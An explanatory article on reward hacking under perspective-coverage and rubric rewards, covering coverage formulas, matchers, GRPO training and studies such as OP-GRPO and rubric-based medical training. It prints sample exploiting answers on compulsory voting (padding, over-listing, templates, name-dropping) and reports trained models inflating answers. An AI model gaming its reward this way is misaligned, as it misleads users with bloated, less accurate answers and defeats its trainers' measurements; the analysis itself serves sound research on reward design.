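# How answers exploit rewards for covering many perspectives: length, lists, stock phrases and named views

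## What is a perspective-coverage reward, and what counts as exploiting it?

A perspective-coverage reward is a score that developers can use to train a language model. The score rises with the share of reasonable views on a contested question that the model's answer includes. An answer that presents four of five known views scores higher than one that presents two.

A perspective-coverage reward aims at Overton pluralism. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) contrast this aim with the usual training methods, which fit a model to averaged human preferences and so treat disagreement as noise. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term from political science for the range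 of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A single response is Overton-pluralistic if it synthesises all the answers in the window. This standard is demanding, and the scores in use mostly check only whether each view is present.

Take the question whether voting should be compulsory, with a small fine for people who stay at home. A list of reference perspectives, the views against which a program checks an answer, might read:

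1. Duty: voting is something citizens owe one another, like jury service, so the state may require it.
2. Equal voice: compulsion brings poorer and younger people to the polls, so parties can no longer ignore them.
3. Liberty: the right to vote includes the right to abstain, and a fine punishes people for using it.
4. Careless votes: people who vote only to avoid a fine choose badly, and the result reflects the public's wishes less well.
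5. Easier voting: many people stay home because voting is inconvenient, so the state should remove obstacles instead of issuing fines.

This list is an illustration and does not come from a survey. For real lists, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar replies, and dropping groups with too little support. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the edge of the window is hard to find, because what counts as reasonable depends on whom you ask, and that the approach treats plurality "as a problem of listing". This criticizes the aim as much as any reward, but it also matters in practice, because a reward built on a list gives credit for the items on the list and none for explaining who holds each view or where the views conflict.

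### The coverage formula

The basic formula is a fraction:

Coverage = number of reference perspectives matched in the answer ÷ number of all reference perspectives

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction in OvertonBench, a test built on people's ratings of how well an answer represents them. For example, they found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that reflects only the call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each view is weighted by the share of people who hold it, the same answer scores about 0.66. The unweighted fraction therefore rewards covering the 5% view as much as covering the 61% view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can produce false balance, and rewarding every view equally gives a trainer no protection against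 that.

Coverage is a form of recall. It measures the share of wanted content that is present and ignores anything else in the answer. Precision, the share of present content that is wanted, partly corrects for this. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, lists a way of measuring both precision and recall among the requirements for evaluating Overton pluralism. Precision matters because, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) explain in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a system can look more pluralistic simply by producing more views, including views that nobody supports. They pair coverage with what they call validity, the number of matched perspectives divided by the number of perspectives in the answer, and ask evaluators to merge paraphrases so that one position in two wordings counts once.

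### Who or what decides that a view is present

The numerator depends on the matcher, the program or model that decides whether an answer contains a given reference perspective. Three kinds are common.

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and judges whether the first entails the second. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used one in *Modular Pluralism* to estimate what percentage of the values listed for a situation an answer reflects. They also checked whether a final answer had used comments from several smaller models. They counted a comment as reflected if it entailed at least one sentence of the answer, whatever the rest of the answer contained.

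An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. A matcher based on embedding similarity accepts a pair of sentences when their similarity passes a fixed threshold, without checking how they are logically related. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used this kind of matcher for OP-GRPO, a system that trains models directly on coverage. They found that common moral or legal expressions, and words repeated from the question, raise similarity even where the arguments differ.

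The third option is to ask another language model. Mundada and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, break people's replies into small, non-overlapping claims and test whether an answer covers them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes using a model to make the final judgment. Such a judge can follow an argument across several sentences, which a sentence-level matcher cannot. It can also be too lenient or misread an unfamiliar position, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially for unfamiliar views.

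### How the score changes a model's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this by comparison. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an "advantage":

Advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

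Suppose four answers to the voting question have coverage of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and coverage is the whole reward. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the advantages are roughly −0.9, −0.9, +0.3 and +1.5. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely.

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so if the winning answer happened to open with three empty sentences, the update makes empty openings more likely along with the useful content. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between scores. If three answers score 0.8 and a fourth scores 1.0, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.7, and it would get the same advantage if it had scored 0.82. A trick that wins one extra match can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a real improvement. GRPO also penalises drift from a reference copy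 of the model, which slows good and bad changes alike.

Developers can express the same reward as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt that a judge marks as met or unmet. If each of the five references becomes a criterion such as "the answer mentions that voting is a duty", and all weights are equal, the share of criteria met equals coverage. These criteria are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by containing something. A rubric can also include criteria about what an answer avoids, such as repetition, which the plain coverage fraction does not account for.

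### A good answer and four exploiting versions

Here is a short, good answer to the voting question:

> Supporters say that voting is a duty to fellow citizens, like jury service, and that fines bring out poorer and younger people whom parties otherwise ignore. Opponents say that a free person may refuse to vote, since staying away can be a protest. They also fear that people who vote only to avoid a fine will choose carelessly, making the result a worse guide to what the public wants.

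The 71-word answer gives four of the five views, each with a reason, but leaves out making voting easier. Its coverage is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The honest way to reach 1.0 is to add a sentence: "Others would rather make voting easier, because many people stay home for lack of time rather than interest."

The four versions below reach 1.0 with less effort if the matcher is lenient, meaning that it accepts a sentence on the right topic as a match. How often real matchers are that lenient would have to be measured.

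Padding adds words without adding content:

> Compulsory voting is an important topic that touches on the very nature of democracy. Supporters say that voting is a duty to fellow citizens, like jury service. In other words, citizens owe it to one another to take part. Supporters add that fines bring out poorer and younger people, who might have no voice and whom parties otherwise ignore. Opponents say that a free person may refuse to take part, since staying away can be a protest. Freedom, after all, includes the freedom not to act. They also fear that people who vote only to avoid a fine will choose carelessly, which makes the result a worse guide to what the public wants. The way a country runs its elections can affect turnout too, and all of these factors deserve careful thought.

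The answer has nearly doubled in length. The extra match comes from the last sentence, which is about turnout and the running of elections but doesn't state that anyone prefers easier voting to fines. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulated respondents, screens out such material before counting opinions. Its extraction instructions exclude "Hedging without substance", with "There are many perspectives" as an example. Without such a rule, a matcher compares the filler with the references like any other sentence.

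Over-listing replaces explanation with a long inventory:

> Positions include: voting is a duty; voting is a responsibility; voting is an obligation; turnout should be higher; the poor should vote more; the young should vote more; people should be free to abstain; fines are unjust; uninformed people should not vote; voting should be easier; voters should receive payment; parents should have extra votes.

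The twelve entries match all five references, but several say the same thing in different words, and the last two may have hardly any supporters. Wu and Bodhwani's validity measure detects this exploit because five matches from twelve entries score 0.42, compared with 1.0 for the good answer.

A templated answer runs on stock phrases with slots for topics:

> Some argue that compulsory voting reflects civic duty, while others argue that it restricts freedom. Some point to fairness between groups, while others worry about the quality of votes. Some favour fines, while others favour easier voting. Ultimately, reasonable people disagree.

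Nothing here explains why anyone holds any of these positions. Models readily write this way even without a coverage reward. Feng and colleagues found that models told to reflect diverse values often gave a rigid "On one hand, ... on the other, ... therefore" response.

Name-dropping goes further and gives only labels:

> Civic republicans, egalitarians, libertarians, epistemic democrats and electoral reformers each take a distinct position on compulsory voting.

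A political theorist could reconstruct most of the debate from this sentence, but other readers would learn only five names. A validity score would not penalize the labels or the template, because every position in them is on the list. They differ from the good answer in how much they say about each view, which can be measured separately. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) studied models' written explanations of medical decisions. For each of four values, it recorded whether the explanation discussed the value at all and what proportion of its sentences did so. The study's coverage score is based on the yes-or-no record and averaged 0.86 across models. That figure concerns clinical values, not political opinions, and cannot by itself distinguish a passing mention from a full discussion. The proportion of sentences measures only how much space a value gets, and a model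 could fill that space with repetition.

### When a higher score is an exploit

A change to an answer is an exploit if the score rises while a reader learns no more about the views or about why people hold them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while harming it. Fu and colleagues apply the term to answers that grew longer during training and gained coverage without offering distinct new perspectives. An exploit doesn't have to be intentional, since a model can learn to pad its answers because padded answers happened to score higher than the others in their groups.

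One could run the test by showing the answer to someone new to the issue, taking it away, and asking them to state each view and one reason for it. They should manage four views after either the good answer or the padded one. After the template or the labels, they could name topics or camps but would have to guess the reasons. The over-listed answer is harder to judge because it tells the reader that some people want voting to be easier, which the good answer omits. I would still count it as an exploit, since the reader gains one view without a reason and loses the reasons for four others, but someone who wanted only a list of views might disagree.

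Length alone does not show that an answer is exploiting the reward. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism needs long-form responses that contain several answers, and some disagreements involve more views than others. The test questions that Fu and colleagues use have from five to more than ten reference perspectives. The good answer above takes about 18 words to give a view and its reason, so at that rate an answer with ten views would need about 180 words, without any padding.

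There is also evidence that longer answers can cover more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared models before and after alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. The aligned models gave longer responses, and a single response covered information that had been spread over several samples from the raw model, with less irrelevant material. The paper studied open-ended question answering in general, and its models had no coverage reward to exploit, so it doesn't show that longer answers would still cover more if training rewarded length. A rise in word count during training is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it isn't enough to show that they exploit the reward.

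## Why does a longer answer score higher on coverage?

A longer answer gives the matcher more sentences to compare with each reference perspective. If one matching sentence is enough for full credit on a perspective, and sentences that match nothing don't lower the score, every added sentence is another chance to raise it. This follows from how coverage combines judgments about single sentences, so it holds even for a model that was never trained on the score.

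### One matching sentence is enough

The usual scoring rule comes from *Modular Pluralism*, and later studies reuse it. The test there draws 3,132 situations, such as "taking down 4chan", from a collection called Value Kaleidoscope. Each situation comes with the values it raises, such as free speech, and an explanation of how each value bears on it. These explanations serve as the references. Scoring takes four steps:

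1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence and each reference, have the NLI model choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral.
3. Give the reference a 1 if entailment is the most probable label for at least one sentence, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Average these scores over the references for a situation, then average over situations.

For an answer with sentences s₁ to sₙ and a reference r, the third step is:

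match(r) = max over i of [entailment is the most probable label for sᵢ and r]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Adding items to a list can't lower its maximum. Adding a sentence can therefore turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, as long as the earlier sentences stay unchanged and the matcher judges each sentence separately. Coverage is the average of these scores, so adding a sentence can't lower it either.

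For example, the good answer on compulsory voting lacks only the view that voting should be easier. A fourth sentence adds five comparisons, but only the comparison with the missing view can change the score. If the new sentence is about the history of ballot boxes, coverage stays at 0.8. It also stays at 0.8 if the sentence denies that voting is a duty, because a contradiction is treated the same as a neutral label and the earlier match still counts.

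Fu and colleagues use a stricter rule for their training reward. Each perspective listed in the answer can match only one reference, and each reference can match only one listed perspective. This stops a vague sentence from matching several references, but extra entries still don't lower coverage. If a new entry takes over a reference from an old one, the reference is still covered. The stricter rule also adds a reason to write more, because four entries can never cover five references, however much each entry contains.

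An extra sentence can reduce coverage when people judge the answer as a whole. For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected ratings from 1,209 people in the United States on 60 questions and eight models. A participant who finds an answer bloated or confusing can rate it lower. Longer answers might still score higher on such a test, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee it.

### How quickly the chances add up

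Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of matching a given reference, whatever the other sentences do. The chance that all n sentences miss is 0.95 to the power n, so:

Expected coverage = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The middle column below gives the result for three lengths. The last column applies the same formula to errors, for an answer that never expresses a given view and a matcher that wrongly finds that view in 1% of sentences.

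| Sentences | Expected coverage at a 5% match rate | Chance of crediting an absent view at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Coverage more than doubles when an answer grows from 10 to 40 sentences, even though all the sentences are equally good. Each added sentence contributes less than the one before because fewer references remain to match. The eleventh adds about 3 percentage points and the forty-first about 0.6.

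False matches accumulate in the same way. With ten reference views and 40 sentences, the matcher makes 400 comparisons. Even if only 1% of them produce a false match, a 40-sentence answer that expresses none of the ten views would get credit for about three. This is the multiple comparisons problem in statistics, where running enough tests produces some positive results by chance.

Sentence-level labels contain errors. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, two reviewers checked 1,119 sentences that a language model had tagged with clinical values and judged the tags justified in about 86% of them. This figure can't replace the 1% in the table, which is an error rate per comparison for a different kind of matcher. But it suggests that a single tagged sentence is weak evidence that an answer discusses a value.

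The formula assumes that each sentence matches a reference independently of the others. Real answers break this assumption in ways that can lower or raise coverage. A paraphrase often gets the same verdict as the sentence it repeats, so ten paraphrases give fewer than ten new chances to match. But a writer who deliberately gives each view its own sentence does much better than chance and could cover five references in five sentences.

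The formula also assumes every reference has the same match rate. Suppose instead that half the references match 10% of sentences and the other half match none. The average rate is still 5%, but expected coverage at 20 sentences is 0.44 instead of 0.64, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however long the answer is. Padding helps most with references that a general remark might match, and hardly at all with unusual arguments that the answer never comes close to making.

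How much each sentence adds to coverage also depends on the matcher. In *Modular Pluralism*, the full system with ChatGPT covered about 29% of values under the main NLI model and 55% under a second one. For an answer of fixed length, the formula can produce that difference only if the match rate per sentence more than doubles. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap on questions with five references, where one of their trained models averaged 43.1 with one NLI model and 71.6 with another. A padded answer needs fewer extra sentences to gain a match when the matcher finds entailment more readily.

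### Costs that coverage leaves out

An added sentence can make an answer worse in ways that recall does not measure. For example, *Modular Pluralism*'s rule does not deduct for false claims, and longer answers tend to contain more of them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. In biographies, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. In descriptions of other subjects, it fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

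Even these small drops can multiply the false claims, because a longer biography makes more claims overall. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many false claims as the 100-word one. It also contains almost five times as many true claims, and a recall score would count only those. The study concerned facts, so it applies to contested opinions only by analogy. An opinion can't be false in the same way as a date, but a long answer has more room to misstate who holds a view or to invent a position.

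Scores that divide by length, such as the sentence proportions in the clinical-values study, can fall when an answer gets longer. If two of an answer's eight sentences discuss patient autonomy, the proportion is 0.25, and adding two sentences on something else lowers it to 0.20. The study's yes-or-no score for autonomy would stay at 1.

### Evidence from health questions

The most direct evidence on sentence counts comes from *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of health questions on which people disagree, such as whether to refuse vaccination. The part that tests coverage has 1,649 situations with about seven values each. *VITAL* scores answers with the NLI model and sentence-by-sentence approach of *Modular Pluralism*.

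They tried four methods on eight models. The first was a plain prompt, and the second added an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. In the third, the main model chose one of several smaller models and used its comment. In the fourth, taken from *Modular Pluralism*, the main model summarised comments from six smaller models.

Shetty and colleagues warn that the NLI evaluation "seems biased towards the number of sentences in the final answer", because each sentence is another chance to entail a value. They also noticed that the summaries sometimes packed several arguments into one sentence, which may lower the entailment scores. A sentence that states two arguments logically entails both, so any such loss is an error by the matcher. Splitting that sentence in two could then raise coverage without adding any ideas.

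Their results for the instruction-tuned models give a sentence count and a coverage score for each of 32 combinations of model and method. They report that the two are correlated but give no coefficient. The coefficient is about 0.81 (own calculation), where 1 would mean that all points lie on a rising straight line. Part of the correlation comes from the summaries, which averaged only 8.5 sentences and 20% coverage. Without them, the correlation across the remaining 24 combinations is about 0.76.

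The figures for the first two methods show both the pattern and its exceptions:

| Model | Sentences, plain prompt | Coverage, plain prompt | Sentences, asked for diverse views | Coverage, asked for diverse views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 11.43 | 20.76% | 11.30 | 22.88% |
| Gemma-7B | 16.80 | 38.60% | 17.88 | 40.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.76 | 32.41% | 12.61 | 34.42% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.81 | 18.93% | 13.11 | 27.41% |
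| LLaMA2-13B | 13.56 | 19.35% | 15.26 | 33.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.31 | 31.29% | 12.65 | 29.43% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 11.58 | 20.77% | 11.27 | 23.68% |
| ChatGPT | 9.23 | 26.70% | 11.63 | 32.22% |

Gemma-7B wrote the longest answers and had the highest coverage under both methods. But a shorter answer can cover more if each sentence is more likely to match a value. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT covered 26.70% of values in 9.23 sentences, while LLaMA2-13B covered 19.35% in 13.56. Under the simple probability formula, each ChatGPT sentence had about a 3.3% chance of matching a given value, compared with about 1.6% for LLaMA2-13B.

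Asking for diverse views raised coverage in some models without making their answers longer. Qwen2.5-7B's answers became more than a sentence shorter on average, yet coverage rose by two points. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-70B also covered more in slightly shorter answers. LLaMA2-13B's answers grew by only 1.7 sentences, but its coverage rose by almost 14 points. At its earlier match rate, the extra sentences would have added about two points, so most of the gain must have come from different content or from wording that the NLI model matched more easily.

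### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Length and coverage could correlate across models even if padding did not raise the coverage score. Some models may have learned more of the relevant values and also happen to write longer answers. Stating more views also usually takes more sentences, so coverage can increase length as well as the reverse. Lake, Choi and Durrett's finding that longer aligned answers can hold more information fits this second explanation.

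Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation across the four methods is about 0.86 (own calculation) after subtracting each model's own averages. But the methods differ in more than length, since one prompts for diverse values and another compresses six comments into a summary. Also subtracting the average differences between methods leaves a correlation of about 0.7, based on only 32 pairs. That correlation still doesn't show whether longer answers contain more ideas or more filler.

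Human judgments give some reason to doubt the metric. When Shetty and colleagues compared the summaries with answers to the diverse-views prompt, people preferred the summaries more often than GPT-4 did, although the longer prompted answers still won more often overall. So the summaries' low NLI coverage may be partly due to their form. But people may also have liked the summaries for reasons other than how many values they contained.

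Another of their tests varied the amount of text more directly. They replaced the six smaller models with copies of one model playing different health-related roles, and scored all the comments together before any summary. Coverage of values rose from 44.16% with six roles to 49.37% with ten. If each comment had the same independent chance of matching a value, ten roles should have covered about 62%. The shortfall suggests that the added roles largely repeated what the first six had said, or that none of the roles could match some of the values. The added roles may also have raised coverage by contributing real views as well as extra chances of a match.

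## What happens to answers when a model is trained on coverage?

The health-question results compare finished models, so they can't show whether a coverage reward makes answers longer. Fu and colleagues tracked a model's answers while training it on coverage with OP-GRPO. The answers kept getting longer unless a second reward favoured distinct perspectives. A larger experiment with medical and science questions shows how a similar reward affects answer quality.

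### How OP-GRPO scores an answer

The training data came from ValuePrism, the dataset of the Value Kaleidoscope project. It links about 31,000 social situations to 218,000 machine-written perspectives, which people then checked. Of the 31,028 situations that Fu and colleagues prepared, 16,123 had at least one perspective that made the same point as another under a different label. They removed these duplicates, had a language model write new perspectives where only three or four remained, and ended with 30,781 situations, each with at least five perspectives.

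The model first learned a fixed format by imitating 16,000 example answers, and was then trained with GRPO on 12,000 situations. In this format, an answer opens with a list of perspectives, each written as "In the perspective of" followed by a name and an explanation, and ends with a summary in ordinary prose, which is the part meant for users. The program calculates coverage from the list alone.

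The total reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Coverage** depends on the share of reference perspectives that the list matches, with each entry matching at most one reference.
- **Uniqueness** depends on the share of listed perspectives that are distinct. The program groups entries that are too similar and divides the number of groups by the number of entries.
- **Format** adds up to 0.2 for correct tags, for entries that follow the template, and for reusing their names in the summary. Near-duplicate lines cost 0.2, but this part can't fall below zero.

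Coverage and uniqueness pay in steps:

| Share of references matched | Coverage reward | Share of entries that are distinct | Uniqueness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% or less | 0 |
| Under 20% | 0.3 | Over 60%, up to 80% | 0.1 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.6 | Over 80%, under 100% | 0.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 0.9 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 1.2 | | |
| 80% or more | 1.5 | | |

The compulsory voting question has five references, and four matches already earn the full 1.5, so adding the missing sentence about making voting easier would not increase the reward. With ten references, a model usually needs two more matches to reach the next step, so adding a single new view often doesn't increase the reward either.

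The uniqueness reward penalises repetition but not irrelevance. Adding a distinct entry that matches no reference leaves the score unchanged if every other entry is distinct, and can raise it if the list contains a duplicate. For example, a list of five entries with one duplicate is 80% distinct and earns 0.1. Adding a sixth, distinct entry makes it 83% distinct and raises the reward to 0.2.

The reward doesn't refer to length. The only limit is a cap of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained models' summaries average between 314 and 349 tokens, so they could be much longer without reaching the cap.

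### Training with and without the uniqueness reward

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small three-billion-parameter model, with and without the uniqueness reward. Answer lengths diverged after step 20, continuing to grow without the reward but settling within a stable range with it.

They also varied the balance between coverage and uniqueness. This table gives the results for questions with five and with ten references, with coverage measured by an NLI model instead of the embedding model that supplied the training reward:

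| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage, 5 references | Uniqueness, 5 references | Coverage, 10 references | Uniqueness, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 (no uniqueness reward) | 53.9 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 (their choice) | 54.6 | 97.7 | 42.3 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 | 37.1 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 99.0 | 32.0 | 99.2 |

With coverage and uniqueness weighted 5:1, the uniqueness reward reduced repetition without reducing coverage. With five references, moving from 5:1 to 3:1 raised uniqueness by only 0.8 points but lowered coverage by 5.8, and moving to 1:1 lowered coverage by another 5.1. One plausible reason is that the surest way to avoid duplicates is to list fewer perspectives, since a list with one entry is always 100% unique.

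### Did the extra text earn any reward?

Fu and colleagues conclude that, without the uniqueness reward, the model inflated its answers to raise coverage artificially, which they call reward hacking. Their account makes clear that the answers grew longer, but the coverage figures don't show that this helped. The version whose answers kept getting longer scored 53.9 on five references, slightly below the 54.6 of the version whose answer length settled. On ten references the two scored almost the same.

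The model may still have been exploiting its reward. Training used the embedding-based matcher, which may have counted matches in the extra text that the NLI model did not. Most of the extra text may also have been in the list, which the program scores during training, while the later NLI test may have used the summary. Fu and colleagues do use the summary when they track NLI scores during training, and they report that its length stays stable.

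The other possibility is that the extra text neither raised nor lowered the reward. In that case the answers drifted longer, which is a flaw in the reward but not reward hacking in the sense of raising the measured score. Breaking down the training rewards of the two versions into coverage and the number of entries would help to distinguish these explanations.

Repeated entries can't account for much of the extra text. By Fu and colleagues' definition, 91.4% uniqueness means that about one entry in twelve repeated another, compared with about one in 43 at the 5:1 setting. The rest of the growth probably came from distinct entries that matched no reference, or from longer explanations of the same entries. This doesn't fit well with the description of the growth as a substitute for distinct perspectives, although an entry can be distinct without being worth including.

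The reward for avoiding duplicates held length down even though duplicates were fairly rare. It may have worked as an indirect length penalty, because long lists have many more pairs of entries that might be too similar. Ten entries form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If the program judged 0.5% of pairs to be duplicates, independently of one another, a list of ten would have about an 80% chance of earning the full uniqueness reward and a list of twenty about 39%.

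GRPO can turn that small penalty into a large training signal. Suppose four answers reach the same coverage step and have the same format score, but one contains a duplicate and gets 0.2 for uniqueness instead of 0.3. That difference is tiny compared with the coverage reward, but it produces advantages of about +0.6 for the three clean answers and −1.7 for the other. Without the uniqueness reward, all four answers would tie, and the comparison would not train the model to favor the shorter list.

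Models in other fields have learned to list more when a reward counts matches. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe emotions in its own words, and reports that the model produced long strings of emotion words because the scoring rule ignored synonyms and each new word was another chance to match the correct answer. That rule closely resembles a coverage reward with no penalty for repetition.

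A second case comes from video search. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites users' queries and earns more reward when the new query fits videos they clicked on better than videos they ignored. The model began adding clauses that named several things the user might have meant. These broader queries scored higher because the relevance scorer slightly favoured overlapping words and clicked videos covered a wider range of topics than ignored ones. In both cases the added text raised the score, but the OP-GRPO figures don't show whether added text had the same effect.

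### Could GRPO itself make answers longer?

The training algorithm may also contribute to the growth. The original form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each token of a 400-token answer counts half as much as each token of a 200-token answer.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that among answers scoring above the group average, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement per token, which favours brevity, while among answers scoring below it, longer ones get a weaker penalty per token, which favours length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias towards length may explain part of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

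The practical effect of this is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "not very significant" in GRPO, because above-average and below-average answers generally balance out within a training step. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that, under GRPO's averaging, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. This is consistent with the bias, but a model might also write more when a problem is difficult for it.

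OP-GRPO may not have had this bias. Fu and colleagues print the original formula, but they trained with a software library called verl. According to the documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, verl averages over all tokens together by default, which gives every token the same weight. Fu and colleagues do not state whether they changed this setting.

Whichever setting Fu and colleagues used, they presumably used it for both versions, so it alone can't explain why answers kept growing in only one of them. But it could have caused the growth that the uniqueness reward then stopped. The comparison is good evidence that the uniqueness reward limits length, but weaker evidence that the coverage reward causes the growth, because they did not train a version without the coverage reward.

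Whether reinforcement learning lengthens text depends on the reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the final label was correct. The model's explanations earned no reward, so they shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. A coverage reward, by contrast, can give credit for text in the answer.

### Longer answers or better coverage?

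OP-GRPO with the uniqueness reward raised measured coverage much more than extra length would explain. Qwen2.5-3B's coverage was 16.6 with a plain prompt asking for a single paragraph and 46.7 after training, while the average length of its user-facing text grew from 162 to 327 tokens. If each stretch of text had stayed as likely to match a reference as before, the added length would have raised coverage to only about 31 (own calculation).

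In a Llama model of the same size, coverage rose while answers got shorter. When asked explicitly for several perspectives, the model wrote 806 tokens and scored 21.2. After OP-GRPO training, its summaries averaged 349 tokens and it scored 45.6. These token counts exclude the list that precedes each summary. In one full example from Fu and colleagues, on playing video games when there is no work to do, the list is about as long as the summary, so the trained model writes roughly twice as much as was counted.

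The gains are also smaller on questions from another source. The training and test questions above come from the same dataset, so the model could learn how its references are usually worded as well as which views to include. Fu and colleagues therefore ran an adapted version of OvertonBench, in which a language model judged whether answers included people's stated opinions. The trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.359, compared with 0.326 for the same model prompted for multiple perspectives. On the original dataset, the scores were 46.7 and 27.2. The two scales measure different things, but the much smaller gap suggests some of the improvement was specific to the training data.

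The video game answer also shows that perspectives can still overlap after the length has settled. The question belongs to the group with five references, but the answer lists ten perspectives. Despite the uniqueness reward, three of them, on autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy, all say that people may choose how to spend their free time.

### The same incentive in medicine and science

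Coverage is a special case of a rubric reward, with one equally weighted criterion per reference. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here w is the weight of criterion c, and s is the answer's score on it. Experiments with rubrics can therefore show what happens when a reward depends mostly on what an answer includes.

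Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then evaluated the results.

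They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one asks the judge to check. Criteria that check whether an answer includes something, such as three symptoms or advice to visit a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because it is easy to list what an answer should contain, but hard to list all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or off the point.

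In the medical run with the stronger judge, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer. Specific factual statements also rose, from 21.1% to 33.7%, so the model did not improve only on stock phrases. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

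### When judges put the rubric aside

Mahmoud and colleagues next used the three evaluating models to compare the trained model with the original, both with and without the rubrics. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but the original won on 78.4% without them. Both comparisons produced a clear winner in 432 cases, and in 304 of these the trained model won with the rubrics and the original won without them.

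The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

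The fall in conciseness is by far the largest change. On the judges' scale, 4 means some unnecessary content and 1 means extreme padding, and the trained model's answers ended up between the two. All three judges found that completeness improved, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

The judges, however, had instructions to rate answers on five dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. Judges with different instructions might be more forgiving of a long, thorough answer. The loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences, since they had to count false claims.

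Mahmoud and colleagues say the longer answers exploited the reward, because the reward rose while overall quality fell. But with the stronger judge, the training score and the evaluating models' score on the rubric stayed close together, so the answers did contain much of the content they were credited for. A patient could learn more from such an answer, but would have to find the useful content among unneeded text and a larger number of errors.

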